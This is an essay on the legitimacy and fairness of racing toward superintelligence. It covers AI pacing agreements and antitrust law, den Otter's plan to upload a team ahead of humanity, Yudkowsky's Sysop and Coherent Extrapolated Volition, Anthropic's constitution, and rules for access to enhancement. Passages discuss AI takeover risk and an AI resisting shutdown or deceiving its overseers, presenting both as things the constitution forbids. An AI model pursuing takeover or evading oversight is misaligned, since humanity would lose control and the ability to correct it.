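How much of its lead a leading company keeps depends on whether the limit takes effect on a shared date or at a particular level of capability. Suppose two companies' capabilities each double every three months and one company is three months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. They agree to slow to one doubling a year. If both slow down on the same day, the leader remains twice as capable, and the follower needs a year instead of three months to reach the leader's current level. If the limit applies only above the level the leader has just reached, the follower can still get there in three months, by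 which time the leader is only 19% ahead.

Anthropic's waiting period is closer to the second arrangement, because it applies only to a company whose new model advances the frontier. Followers therefore have some chance to catch up, and they may overtake the leader if only the leader waits.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact between competitors to improve their products more slowly could easily look like one. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in Buist v. Anthropic, alleging such a pact. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. In their complaint, they rely on press reports and executives' public statements rather than leaked documents,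 and treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance.

Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies could argue that they were cooperating on safety, which may be a sufficient defence for a testing body. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a special exemption, and several thought courts could tell genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a disguised restraint on competition. Many still wanted guidance, for example through business review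 letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

But one expert warned against weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all, citing a Supreme Court case involving the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected that justification. If courts treated AI the same way, sincere motives would not justify an agreement solely about the speed of development.

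AI companies have sought an exemption from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt in Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and that the administration was hostile to the idea. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

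Two ways around the problem do not need an exemption. A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did in November, since a decision it makes alone is not an agreement. Or the government can set the pace by law, so that companies do not need to agree on one. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation partly for this reason, and also argued that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. Acting alone is legally safer but leaves the incentive to race in place, so a lasting pacing scheme probably has to come from a government.

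### Rivals outside the agreement

Companies that stay outside an agreement can catch up with those inside it or get ahead. Amodei wants governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitments, which would cover American holdouts but not Chinese ones. He would use export controls on chips to slow Chinese developers while seeking agreements with Beijing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

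Whether that is enough depends on how long a slowdown has to last. The American lead of 6–12 months could absorb the six-week delay several times over, especially if the delay really sets progress back by only a few days. It might even cover the shorter end of Amodei's extra year or two. But Lifland thinks it will take many years to get the risk very low, because researchers are not close to knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence. No plausible American lead would last that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

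He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei regards even a temporary pause as undesirable because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Their disagreement about China is largely a disagreement about how long alignment would take. A lead of about a year is worth protecting if a year or two of extra work would make superintelligence safe, but it would run out long before the work was finished if that took ten years.

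### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

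Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. In a post quoted in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies by slowing them down. He thought regulation's effect on large companies depended on what the rules required.

That is right, so the objection applies to some of his proposals more than others. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier slows whoever is ahead. But if every company had to slow down on the same day, today's leaders would keep their position, and a newcomer would need much longer to reach them. Testing and resident evaluators also cost a small company proportionally more, unless the law exempts companies well behind the frontier. A standards body funded by the largest developers might unintentionally write rules that suit them.

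Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic has not slowed the others at all. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race, because even Anthropic's standards are, in his view, woefully inadequate.

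## Who may join, and who gave the group the right

Suppose everything goes as den Otter hoped. A thousand people upload at the same moment, nobody gains a lead during the ascent, and the thousand new Powers deter one another from then on. The members have treated each other fairly. But nearly all of the roughly six billion people alive in 1999 would be in the position den Otter most wanted to avoid. They would live alongside minds they could neither match nor resist, and synchronising the uploads would change only how many of those minds there were.

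Den Otter had said that he did not want anyone "else" to have a head start, but his team as a whole would have an enormous one. He defended this by saying that anybody could have joined.

### An offer open to everyone

When Yudkowsky remarked in 1998 that the plan sounded elitist, den Otter answered that it was elitist only because so few people would see the Singularity coming. He said everyone was free to join, but that he had told hundreds of people about it on the web and almost nobody would listen. "I have chosen myself," he wrote, "and so can you or anyone else." The next summer he wrote more harshly that people excluded themselves through indifference, defeatism or wishful thinking, and that those who stayed out for fear of being cheated would "die like the lemmings they are".

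This defence has some merit. Someone who hears a warning, understands it and dismisses it has less reason to complain than someone who never heard it. Den Otter also did not require any particular ancestry, nationality or creed.

But his offer would have collapsed if many people had accepted it. Den Otter thought that serious transhumanists would each have a better than 1% chance of uploading in the first wave, "simply because 99.99...% of the world's population lacks vision". That leaves at most 600,000 people. When Yudkowsky asked whether he meant to upload six million at once, den Otter admitted that there might be practical problems, but thought the question hardly relevant because so few would be interested. The members' prospects therefore depended on nearly everyone else staying away. Den Otter had urged Yudkowsky to build a life raft, but one with room for six thousand people would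 not be open to all six billion, even if nobody was barred from boarding.

A really open offer would first have to reach people in a form they could judge. Den Otter expected some of humanity to be "still in the stone age" when the Singularity came, and those people, like small children, can hardly have excluded themselves by wishful thinking. His list of reasons for staying out also omits people who understand the plan and reject it, such as Yudkowsky, who knew it as well as anybody and thought it would fail.

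Joining would also take money. In March 1999 den Otter predicted that the technology for true uploading would never become mainstream. He expected one or several laboratories to build expensive prototypes, and the Singularity to follow quickly. He thought the first to transcend would have the best combination of "knowledge, wealth, determination and blind luck", and he had already told the list that money was life. A poor person could join such a project only if richer members paid, and he mentioned no rule requiring them to.

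People would also have little time to join. If the Singularity follows at once, anyone who changes their mind a week late is permanently excluded, as is everyone born the following year. The team could wait for latecomers, but each delay gives a rival more time to finish. The gradual route would exclude people even earlier, since a newcomer would have to catch up with members who had been enhancing themselves for years.

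The hardest requirement to meet is a safe way to refuse. Den Otter's main reason for joining was that anyone who didn't would be at the mercy of those who did. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) considers the much milder case of a weak democratic state that can hardly stay out of the World Trade Organization without serious harm, and denies that such a state's consent is enough to make the organisation legitimate. If that is right about trade rules, a person who joins a team because its members might otherwise kill them has not endorsed the team at all. Joining would count as endorsement only if people could refuse and live on safely as humans. Den Otter could not guarantee this, and if he could have, most people would have had no need to join.

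### What the team would do to other people

Even a group that anyone may join needs some right to endanger the people who stay outside it. Den Otter thought outsiders' chance of survival was probably better than 10%, so by his estimate they might face a nearly 90% risk of death from a project they had never agreed to.

He could reply that nobody can get consent from six billion people, that requiring it would let one person veto a project that would save all the others, and that people impose risks on strangers without asking whenever they drive. This is a good argument against requiring everyone's consent to everything. But a driver's risk to others is tiny, the others may drive too, and a court can hold the driver to account afterwards. An ascending team offers outsiders none of these protections.

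He also argued from necessity that somebody would probably build an AI anyway, and that humanity would be no worse off with his uploads than with that AI. Yudkowsky similarly defended his own project by pointing to the wars he expected if he waited. If two projects can each justify endangering the public by what would otherwise happen, neither has to show that the public would be worse off if both stopped.

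Necessity would be a strong defence if extinction were the only alternative, as Yudkowsky believed. Den Otter disagreed, telling him that most people would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war and that humanity could very likely hold out against runaway nanotechnology. He was trying to show that there was time to wait for uploading. If he was right, there was also time to ask other people what they thought.

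The question of who was entitled to decide came up directly that November, though about Yudkowsky's AI. Somebody on the list told him that once he activated it, "you and you alone will have passed judgement on the world". Yudkowsky replied that the superintelligence would pass judgement, since he was not "the smartest being in this chain of causality". Charlie Stross, a science-fiction writer, quoted both remarks and wrote that he found the whole framework of the debate "somewhat disturbing". He pointed out that nobody yet knew whether uploading was possible, and that if neurons did much of their computing internally, estimates of the brain's complexity might be too low by ten or twelve orders of magnitude. He also asked where "this paranoia" was coming from, since he expected there to be enough matter for everyone to compute with, perhaps for many years, before superintelligences needed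 to compete with ordinary people for it.

Stross disputed the facts that made the question seem urgent to both sides. His point about resources only partly answers den Otter, who expected a Power to remove potential rivals as well as take their matter. But it puts the burden of proof on people who want to act quickly.

Yudkowsky's own answer is unconvincing. A superintelligence can judge the world only after somebody has decided to create it, and that decision is the crucial one for everyone else because it is the last one they could have prevented. His argument in March was better. He wrote that neither he nor Lee Daniel Crocker would do anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to reach "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with", and he saw no reason to trust the two of them less "for having figured this out ahead of the crowd". If every starting point led to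 the same truth, it would not matter who started. But outsiders would have to trust the builder's claim that they did, and Yudkowsky later abandoned the theory.

Den Otter was also prepared to hold other people back. A rational person, he wrote, would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". He once remarked, with a winking smiley, that it wouldn't be very hard to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would do it, but said it would gain only a few years. Den Otter answered that this might be enough to tip the balance towards uploading. Yudkowsky did not mind if other people worked on uploading, but he objected to someone who insisted that his own technology come first and was "willing to deliberately slow others down".

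The best defence of delay is that it protects everybody. Yudkowsky himself estimated that his AI was as likely as not to turn out hostile, and stopping someone about to take that risk looks like defending others, whatever the motive. He played down the benefit of delay, calculating that ten more years for six billion people would add only about 1% to all the years humans had ever lived. But that is still sixty billion years of life, which most of those people would presumably want.

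However, den Otter's delay would end when his team was ready, whether or not anyone else was safe, so outsiders would escape one risk and then face another. He would also have been the judge in his own case. A law could restrain both projects, but den Otter thought that government bans "should be no problem for a dedicated group". He wanted the power to stop others without being stopped himself. The AI executives who called for a slower pace in 2026 at least asked for laws that would apply to their own companies.

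His plan to test uploading on people who did not grasp its potential raises a different problem. He preferred such subjects "for obvious reasons", presumably because anyone who understood might upgrade on the spot and get ahead of the team. So the subjects' ignorance protected the team, and telling them the truth would have removed that protection.

Patients in a drug trial need to know what is at stake for themselves, even if they needn't know what the drug will earn. Den Otter's gamers would think they were trying out a game while they briefly held what he considered the most valuable position in history, and then he would put them back in their brains to wait with the rest of humanity. He could say that they would be eager and that a reversible procedure would not hurt them much, but they still wouldn't know what was at stake for them. He could have made this fair by telling them everything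 and giving them places on the team, but the team would then have to trust its first uploads not to run ahead, which he wanted to avoid.

The later tests on slowed-down copies are worse. Den Otter suggested that free will "could be 'surgically removed' from the test copies". A copy might remember agreeing to the experiment, but it could not change its mind about being deleted.

Finally, nobody could hold the members to account once they had ascended. Den Otter said that whatever happened next "wouldn't be a human problem anymore", but anyone who was still human would surely disagree. The most attractive defence is that the results might be very good, but good results would not show that the team had a right to take the chance. Even if the members cured diseases, prevented wars and treated people better than any government ever has, and people were grateful, the team would be like a stranger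 who bets someone's savings on a horse without permission and wins.

### Who should have had a say

According to the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray (2024) examine in *The All-Affected Principle*, people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The philosopher Robert Goodin noticed that this can be circular, since who is affected may depend on what the voters decide. Outsiders would all have had a claim to vote if den Otter's team voted to ascend, but not if it voted to go home, because that decision wouldn't affect them. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most questions means nearly everyone on Earth.

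*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts this as the only coherent reading but objects that the principle can then no longer draw the boundaries of democratic communities, which was its original purpose. That is a real problem when deciding who should vote on a town's new road, but it matters much less for a project that might kill or transform everyone. The critique also questions whether people with unequal interests should have equal votes, but here each person has at least a life at stake.

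It is harder to say when outsiders acquire their claim. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether a decision must actually affect a person's interests, or only probably or possibly. If a possible effect were enough, everyone would be entitled to a vote even on den Otter's website. Requiring certainty would give outsiders a vote only when it was too late to be useful. A sensible threshold lies in between, probably well before the team has a machine that works on humans.

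A rival principle gives a vote to everyone who is subject to the laws. It would cover people living under Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would enforce rules on them all. But it would not cover outsiders if den Otter's Powers wiped them out without ever subjecting them to any law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-affected principle must supplement this one in any case. People in danger of being killed by a group that doesn't govern them are a good example of why.

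None of this explains how six billion people could exercise their influence. Buchanan and Keohane think worldwide democracy is out of reach for now, because no global public regularly discusses common problems and many states are themselves undemocratic. They ask instead what would give an international institution the right to rule, rather than just lead people to believe it has that right. In their view, it should normally have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative could provide much better, and roughly live up to its own stated goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to criticise it and to dispute whom it answers to.

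They wrote these standards for bodies such as the Security Council, but Keohane later adapted them to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. It is therefore fair to apply them to den Otter's team. The team would ignore governments' objections and expose everyone to a large risk of death. It would do better on openness, since den Otter said his plan was "all over the web", although he added that organisations might advance the cause "without them ever knowing".

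Buchanan and Keohane allow an exception that is the most careful version of the reply from necessity. An institution that fails one or two of the tests might still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, if doing without it would be bad enough, and if there is reason to believe it is able and willing to correct the fault. Den Otter might have argued that his group met the first two conditions. But he did not know what its members would want after ascending, so he could not promise that they would correct anything, and no outsider could make them.

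Inspection would not help for long either. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. A buyer may reasonably infer that something is wrong. Outsiders could in principle examine the team's plans before it ascends, but afterwards no human could understand the Power well enough to inspect it, even if it were perfectly honest.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains why such power is objectionable even if its holders never abuse it. He defines domination as being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices more or less at will. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets them say what they like. In Pettit's terms, the worker has latitude but not freedom, because they speak by permission. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit describes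 the Romans' example of a slave whose master is so kind and gullible that "the slave can run rings around him". The Romans still considered the slave unfree. Outsiders who lived happily under benevolent Powers would be unfree in the same way, and unlike the slave, they would not be able to outwit those with power over them.

Pettit counts people as free in this sense if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if their protection is imperfect. He thinks social norms or the threat of ostracism may sometimes restrain the rich well enough. But a Power that needs nobody's company or esteem would not have these reasons to hold back.

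Den Otter gave this standard more weight than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky argued in March 2000 that a person inside a Sysop would be no less free, "with freedom measured in terms of available actions", than in a universe divided between separate Powers. Den Otter replied that such a person could go anywhere but would carry a partial prison around in their head, and he preferred a smaller domain where he was master. He had also written that being completely at someone's mercy "is never a good idea". Pettit would agree, but would demand the same independence for every citizen, and den Otter's plan secured it only for the members. Max More went further than either man and said he did not think total control desirable "even if it were me who had that total control".

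Yudkowsky might answer that a Sysop bound by fixed rules cannot interfere at will and is therefore more like a law than a master. This is a fair point, but it makes it crucial who writes the rules. He considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because he thought the resulting public anxiety would do more harm than the lack of an override. The programmers would dominate everyone else if they had an override, but without one nobody could repair a mistake in the rules.

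Pettit contrasts domination with the philosopher Niko Kolodny's related idea of subordination, which requires the people involved to register the difference in power in some way. The contrast matters here because den Otter expected that most people would "simply never know what hit them". People who never notice the Powers would be dominated in Pettit's sense but not subordinated in Kolodny's.

Stross described a similar danger that could arise long before anybody ascended. He expected tools for uploading minds to lead to tools for monitoring and adjusting them. In December 1999 he imagined a political commissar who installs something in a citizen's brain that gives them "a nice warm glow" whenever they think how lucky they are. "It closes off choice," he wrote. If those citizens later told a pollster that they approved of the government, their approval would not be evidence of its legitimacy.

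### Denying the builders a privileged place

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a way to build a superintelligence without imposing its makers' values on everyone else. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these idealised wishes agreed and do little where they conflicted, and it would need less agreement to refrain from something than to do it. The programmers' wishes would count for no more than anybody else's. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no reason to fight over who writes the program. The proposal therefore also addresses den Otter's fear of coming second, because it would no longer matter who built the AI.

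*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a later version. Yudkowsky and Soares would include all living humans. They think this is the obvious choice for people who disagree to settle on, though not ideal. Animals or future generations would count to the extent that living people care about them, or would care if they knew more. If some moral disagreements remained, the AI would look for shared principles about how to handle them.

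But nobody can ask their idealised self what it thinks. A person who disliked what the AI did would have only its assurance that they would approve if they were wiser, and any paternalistic ruler can give the same assurance. The extrapolated wishes might be a good guide to what the AI should do, but they don't give actual people control over it or settle whether anyone may switch it on. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity cannot currently give an AI any particular goals, and they want an international ban on superintelligence whatever people think of their proposal. They also warn that treating superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it first would encourage a "suicide race".

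Bostrom's common good principle, from *Superintelligence*, is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom hoped that researchers would adopt it voluntarily at first, while nobody knew who would succeed, and that it might later become law. He argued that since everyone would bear the risk, fairness requires at least that everyone share in the gains. The "ascension initiative" that den Otter called for would not have met this principle, because it was open to people with any motive.

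The principle restricts what builders may aim at but includes no rule about who checks them. A group could sincerely want to benefit all humanity and still decide alone how much danger humanity should accept. A promised share of the gains also would not compensate people who die in the attempt.

Anthropic tries to restrain builders in another way, through the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. According to the constitution, people who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI might make their cooperation unnecessary, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as those people might have, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It counts a takeover by its own employees, or by the company itself, among the worst outcomes it can imagine.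 Helping any group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments.

Under its constitution, Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by asking whether people gained it through a process widely recognised as fair, whether it remains subject to real checks, and whether they act openly. Den Otter's team would do badly on the first two. The questions resemble Buchanan and Keohane's, but Claude has to apply them in the middle of its work, perhaps with little information about who is making a request and why.

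Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say when people disagree about how to oversee Claude. The constitution's justification is that current laws and norms make the company responsible for Claude, not that Anthropic has any special wisdom. If Anthropic engaged in extreme misconduct through those processes, Claude should stop helping. The company could then retrain it, and Claude should still not deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

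A refusal of this kind might stop a rogue employee. It protects less well against the company as a whole, which writes the constitution and trains the model, and so can change both. Because the text is published, outsiders may notice changes to it, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a model used only inside the company still followed it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says it also trains some specialised models that the document doesn't fully apply to.

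## What fair access to a transformative technology requires

Even if a group had the right to build a technology that makes its users far healthier or more intelligent, somebody would still have to decide who gets it and when, because there probably wouldn't be enough for everyone at first. Den Otter's rule for his own team was that everyone should start together. Applied to the whole world, this rule would mean nobody may use the technology until there is enough for everyone who wants it.

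Philosophers and lawyers have discussed several other rules for access, mostly to medicines and genetic enhancement. *Luck, Genes, and Equality* (2007), for example, compares genetic equality, priority for the worse off, a lottery and a decent minimum for everybody. Most new products go first to the people who can pay for them.

### Five rules for one queue

Suppose 1,000 people want a treatment, and a clinic can make 100 doses a year. The doses can be stored, so at the end of each year the clinic can either hand out that year's 100 or save them. If everyone must start together, nobody gets a dose until the end of year ten.

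A lottery lets the clinic begin after one year. Each person has a 10% chance of being in the first hundred and waits five and a half years on average. Payment also lets the clinic begin after one year, but the richest hundred go first. People usually defend payment by arguing that early buyers finance growth. If their money doubled the clinic's output from the second year on, even the poorest would get their dose by the end of year six.

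The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally that everyone has enough, and that having the same as others does not matter in itself. On this view, the timing depends on how much is enough. If half a dose were enough for a decent life, the clinic could give all thousand people half a dose within five years and the other half afterwards.

Other philosophers would start with the people who are worst off. John Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are unjust unless they most benefit the least advantaged. Derek Parfit described a related view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. Suppose a hundred of the thousand will die shortly after the third year unless treated. Treating the worst off first would save all of them in the first year. A lottery would reach about thirty in time, and a joint start would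 reach none.

Rawls's principle might even permit payment, if the poorest would get their doses sooner that way than under any other arrangement. So when early users speed up access for everyone else, the rules conflict less than they seem to.

Mehlman and Botkin, in *Access to the Genome* (1998), considered options for genetic technology that ranged from halting the Human Genome Project to supplying the technology to everyone regardless of ability to pay. They concluded that the only feasible option was a lottery open to everybody. They feared that a society divided into genetic haves and have-nots would stop believing in equality of opportunity, which they considered the basis of Western democracy.

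Mehlman (2005), in *Genetic Enhancement*, argued against the alternatives. He thought that free enhancement for everyone would be prohibitively expensive, and that giving it to the worst off first would raise serious conceptual and practical difficulties. People with severe cognitive impairments might seem the obvious candidates, but Mehlman would call raising their intelligence therapy, which leaves open who should go first among the healthy. He also rejected Ronald Lindsay's suggestion that society should wait until the technology exists before deciding what justice requires. Mehlman replied that a society that sets no rule has in effect chosen to give enhancement to those who can pay, and that by then only the rich would be enhanced and they would probably not share.

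A lottery stops the wealthy from buying further advantages. But its winners end up as far ahead as paying customers would have been, so it changes who belongs to the elite without preventing one from forming.

### The levelling-down objection

Compared with handing out each year's doses immediately, a joint start deprives the first hundred people of nine years of benefit each, the second hundred of eight years, and so on. The total loss is 100 × (9 + 8 + … + 0), or 4,500 person-years. Nine hundred people lose time without anyone gaining, because the last hundred get their doses at the end of year ten either way.

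Levelling down means making people equal by making some worse off and no one better off. Parfit pointed out that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that levelling down is in one way an improvement. Many people find this absurd. In Kurt Vonnegut's story "Harrison Bergeron", the government makes clever people wear earpieces that interrupt their thoughts with noise, which doesn't make the less clever any better off.

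According to Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the philosopher John Broome thinks fairness requires only that equal claims get equal treatment. If everyone gets the same amount, the distribution is perfectly fair, even if that amount is nothing. Broome adds a separate requirement that claims should be satisfied, and he weighs fairness against the good a distribution does. He would therefore call the joint start the fairest way to run the clinic, but could still say that the clinic should not choose it.

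This also explains the appeal of lotteries. When two people have equal claims to one dose, a lottery gives them equal chances, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for equal shares. The result is still unfair, because only one of them gets the dose. Throwing the dose away would be fairer, so the lottery is right only when the dose does enough good to outweigh the remaining unfairness.

Sometimes the good at stake outweighs the fairness of a lottery. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway. *Fairness Between Competing Claims* objects to separating the two requirements in this way, and argues that fairness itself requires satisfying claims. If that is right, a clinic that stores its doses for ten years is not being fair.

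Piller notes, however, that rivals sometimes prefer that nobody gets the good. Children may give up a family outing rather than toss a coin for it and risk seeing a sibling win. Two competing states may each prefer that a prestigious project goes to neither of them. Piller thinks their complaint about unfairness is valid on Broome's theory. Den Otter had much the same attitude to other people's Powers, but his reasons went beyond envy because he also expected the winner to kill him.

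### When other people's gains hurt those who wait

The levelling-down objection relies on the assumption that people who get access later lose nothing while others go ahead. That is true of a cure for back pain but not of a positional good, whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. A drug that improves exam results is largely positional if the exam selects people for a fixed number of jobs, because every job one candidate gains is lost to another.

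A small addition to the queue shows how much difference this makes. Let a dose be worth one unit of benefit a year to its holder. Let each person still waiting lose h units a year, multiplied by the share of the thousand who already have the treatment. If h is 1 and 300 people have been treated, everyone else loses 0.3 units a year. Someone treated at the end of year j then gains

(10 − j) − h × j(j − 1)/20

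units from yearly distribution, compared with a joint start at the end of year ten.

| Treated at the end of year | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.8 | −6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | −4.5 | −13.5 |
| All 1,000 people in total | 4,500 | 2,850 | −450 |

When h is 1, the last three hundred people do better if everyone waits. The objection then fails because the delay makes somebody better off, although one can still complain that it costs the group 2,850 units overall. People who did not yet know their place in the queue would accept a lottery, because each could expect to gain 2.85 units. When h is 3, waiting is better even in total. Each person could expect to lose 0.45 units in the lottery, so even selfish people would vote for a joint start.

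Power over the people still waiting is more serious, because it can last after the queue should have ended. Suppose the treatment lets the first hundred people close the clinic to everybody else, and that everyone would otherwise live for forty years after year ten. If they closed it, the other nine hundred would lose 39,600 person-years of benefit in total. A joint start would lose 4,500 person-years, so holding everything back is worthwhile if the chance of closure is above about 11%. This counts only the lost treatment, not anything else the first hundred might do.

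The case for starting together therefore depends on what the technology does. It is very weak for a medicine that helps only the patient, but it may be strong enough to justify a long delay when early users can get permanently ahead, provided that the joint start works.

### Slow diffusion as an injustice

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009), in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, draw a similar line without demanding that everyone start together. They don't choose between equality, priority and sufficiency, because they see no sign that philosophers will soon agree. They begin with extreme deprivation, such as the lack of food or safety, which is unjust under most theories if people neither chose nor deserved it. They then add two injustices that can also harm people who are comfortably off.

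Unequal access to a technology can wrong people through domination or exclusion. A communications technology that let its owners control national politics would wrong everyone else, even if their material needs were met. As an example of exclusion, Buchanan and his co-authors imagine biomedical enhancements that allow people to cooperate in new, more complex and extremely productive ways. If most people had them, the unenhanced could barely take part, if at all, and would in effect be "the newly disabled". American law requires public buildings to have ramps because wheelchair users have a right to take part in society. Buchanan and his co-authors think the same reasoning covers people shut out for lack of an enhancement.

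On this account, an innovation spreads "too slowly" if it fails to produce the significant gains in justice that it could, or if it worsens deprivation, domination or exclusion. The standard sets no deadline and does not require anyone to hold back. Buchanan and his co-authors doubt that prohibitions would work, because nobody can predict an innovation's effects well and research tends to move to countries with looser rules. They would instead help people who are behind to catch up.

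Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane propose a treaty organisation, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would deal mainly with high prices due to patents. It would keep a watchlist of innovations that were spreading too slowly. It would first warn a producer privately, then publicly, and finally authorise particular countries to license other firms to make the product for perhaps one to ten years. The institute would pay the patent holder some compensation, since paying nothing would discourage invention, but less than the full monopoly price, which would reward overcharging. They expect that the threat of licensing would usually be enough.

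An assembly of perhaps 32 members would decide, with eight seats each for rich countries, developing countries, charities and innovating firms. Immediate action would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. After a delay of about a year, the institute might relax this requirement. It could also punish governments and companies that threatened a country for using a licence.

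The scheme suits a pill that any competent factory could copy. It would do much less where secrecy or a shortage of machines keeps the technology scarce, because permission to copy a technology does not provide the means. It is also slow, since an institute's warnings, deliberation and waiting periods could easily take two years. That delay matters little for a malaria drug but could be far too long if the leaders are improving themselves. Mehlman sees a "real peril" in introducing enhancement slowly, because the enhanced might take power gradually, without anyone noticing in time to prevent it.

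### Hanson and Hughes on uploads and inequality

Robin Hanson had already argued that delay could make a transition less equal. His *If Uploads Come First* (1994) imagines that uploading arrives before human-level AI. An upload who thinks life on low wages is worth living will keep copying itself until wages fall to that level. Most ordinary humans could then no longer earn a living by working, but total wealth would rise, and anyone who owned shares could get richer without a job. Hanson thought that if politicians had to do something, they should tax uploads and give the money to the losers rather than ban uploading.

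Hanson argued that if politics holds uploading back while computers keep getting cheaper and faster, the first uploads will arrive when copies are cheap and run very fast. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill nearly every job before anybody else got a chance. He concluded that speeding up the research would, if anything, make the outcome more equal. By the same argument, a joint start would put everyone uploaded on the first day on equal terms, but if waiting for them all took years, it would also increase their advantage over people who came later.

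In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's paper a "dismal, elitist utopia", and the two debated it by email in 2006. Hughes wanted a basic income and redistribution from rich to poor. If the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, he would also favour strong regulation to slow the transition, since a rapid one would be "both dangerous and anti-democratic". Hanson replied that he had made a forecast, not a recommendation. He had started with a lightly regulated world because economists usually do, and he was not against redistribution.

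He did ask who counted as poor. A human with a modest income would be far richer than any single upload, so taxing uploads to benefit humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. But a human also needs much more to stay alive, and a family of a million copies might be very rich collectively even if each member owned almost nothing. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", and said he did not have to settle such cases before favouring a roughly equal society.

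Hughes is right that one can support a principle without having settled every case, but any rule about equal access depends on the answer to Hanson's question. The queue had a thousand people, and each could receive one dose. If a person who has been treated can become a thousand people overnight, equal shares per head would reward whoever copies fastest, and equal shares per original person would leave most copies destitute. Hanson was inclined to treat copies as separate people because they would soon diverge. Hughes found the prospect troubling and wondered about a legislature with two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies.

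They also disagreed about how much regulation could achieve. Hanson argued that the further a law pushed upload wages above their unregulated level, the more tempting it would be to evade. Hughes replied that people evade today's labour laws too, which is a reason to enforce them better. Hanson gave the example of an upload that costs $1 a year to run and a legal minimum wage of $100 a year. An employer who needs 10,000 workers could pay them $1 million or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and the copies would not complain. To prevent this, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agreed that the law would need global governance behind it.

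### The cost of waiting

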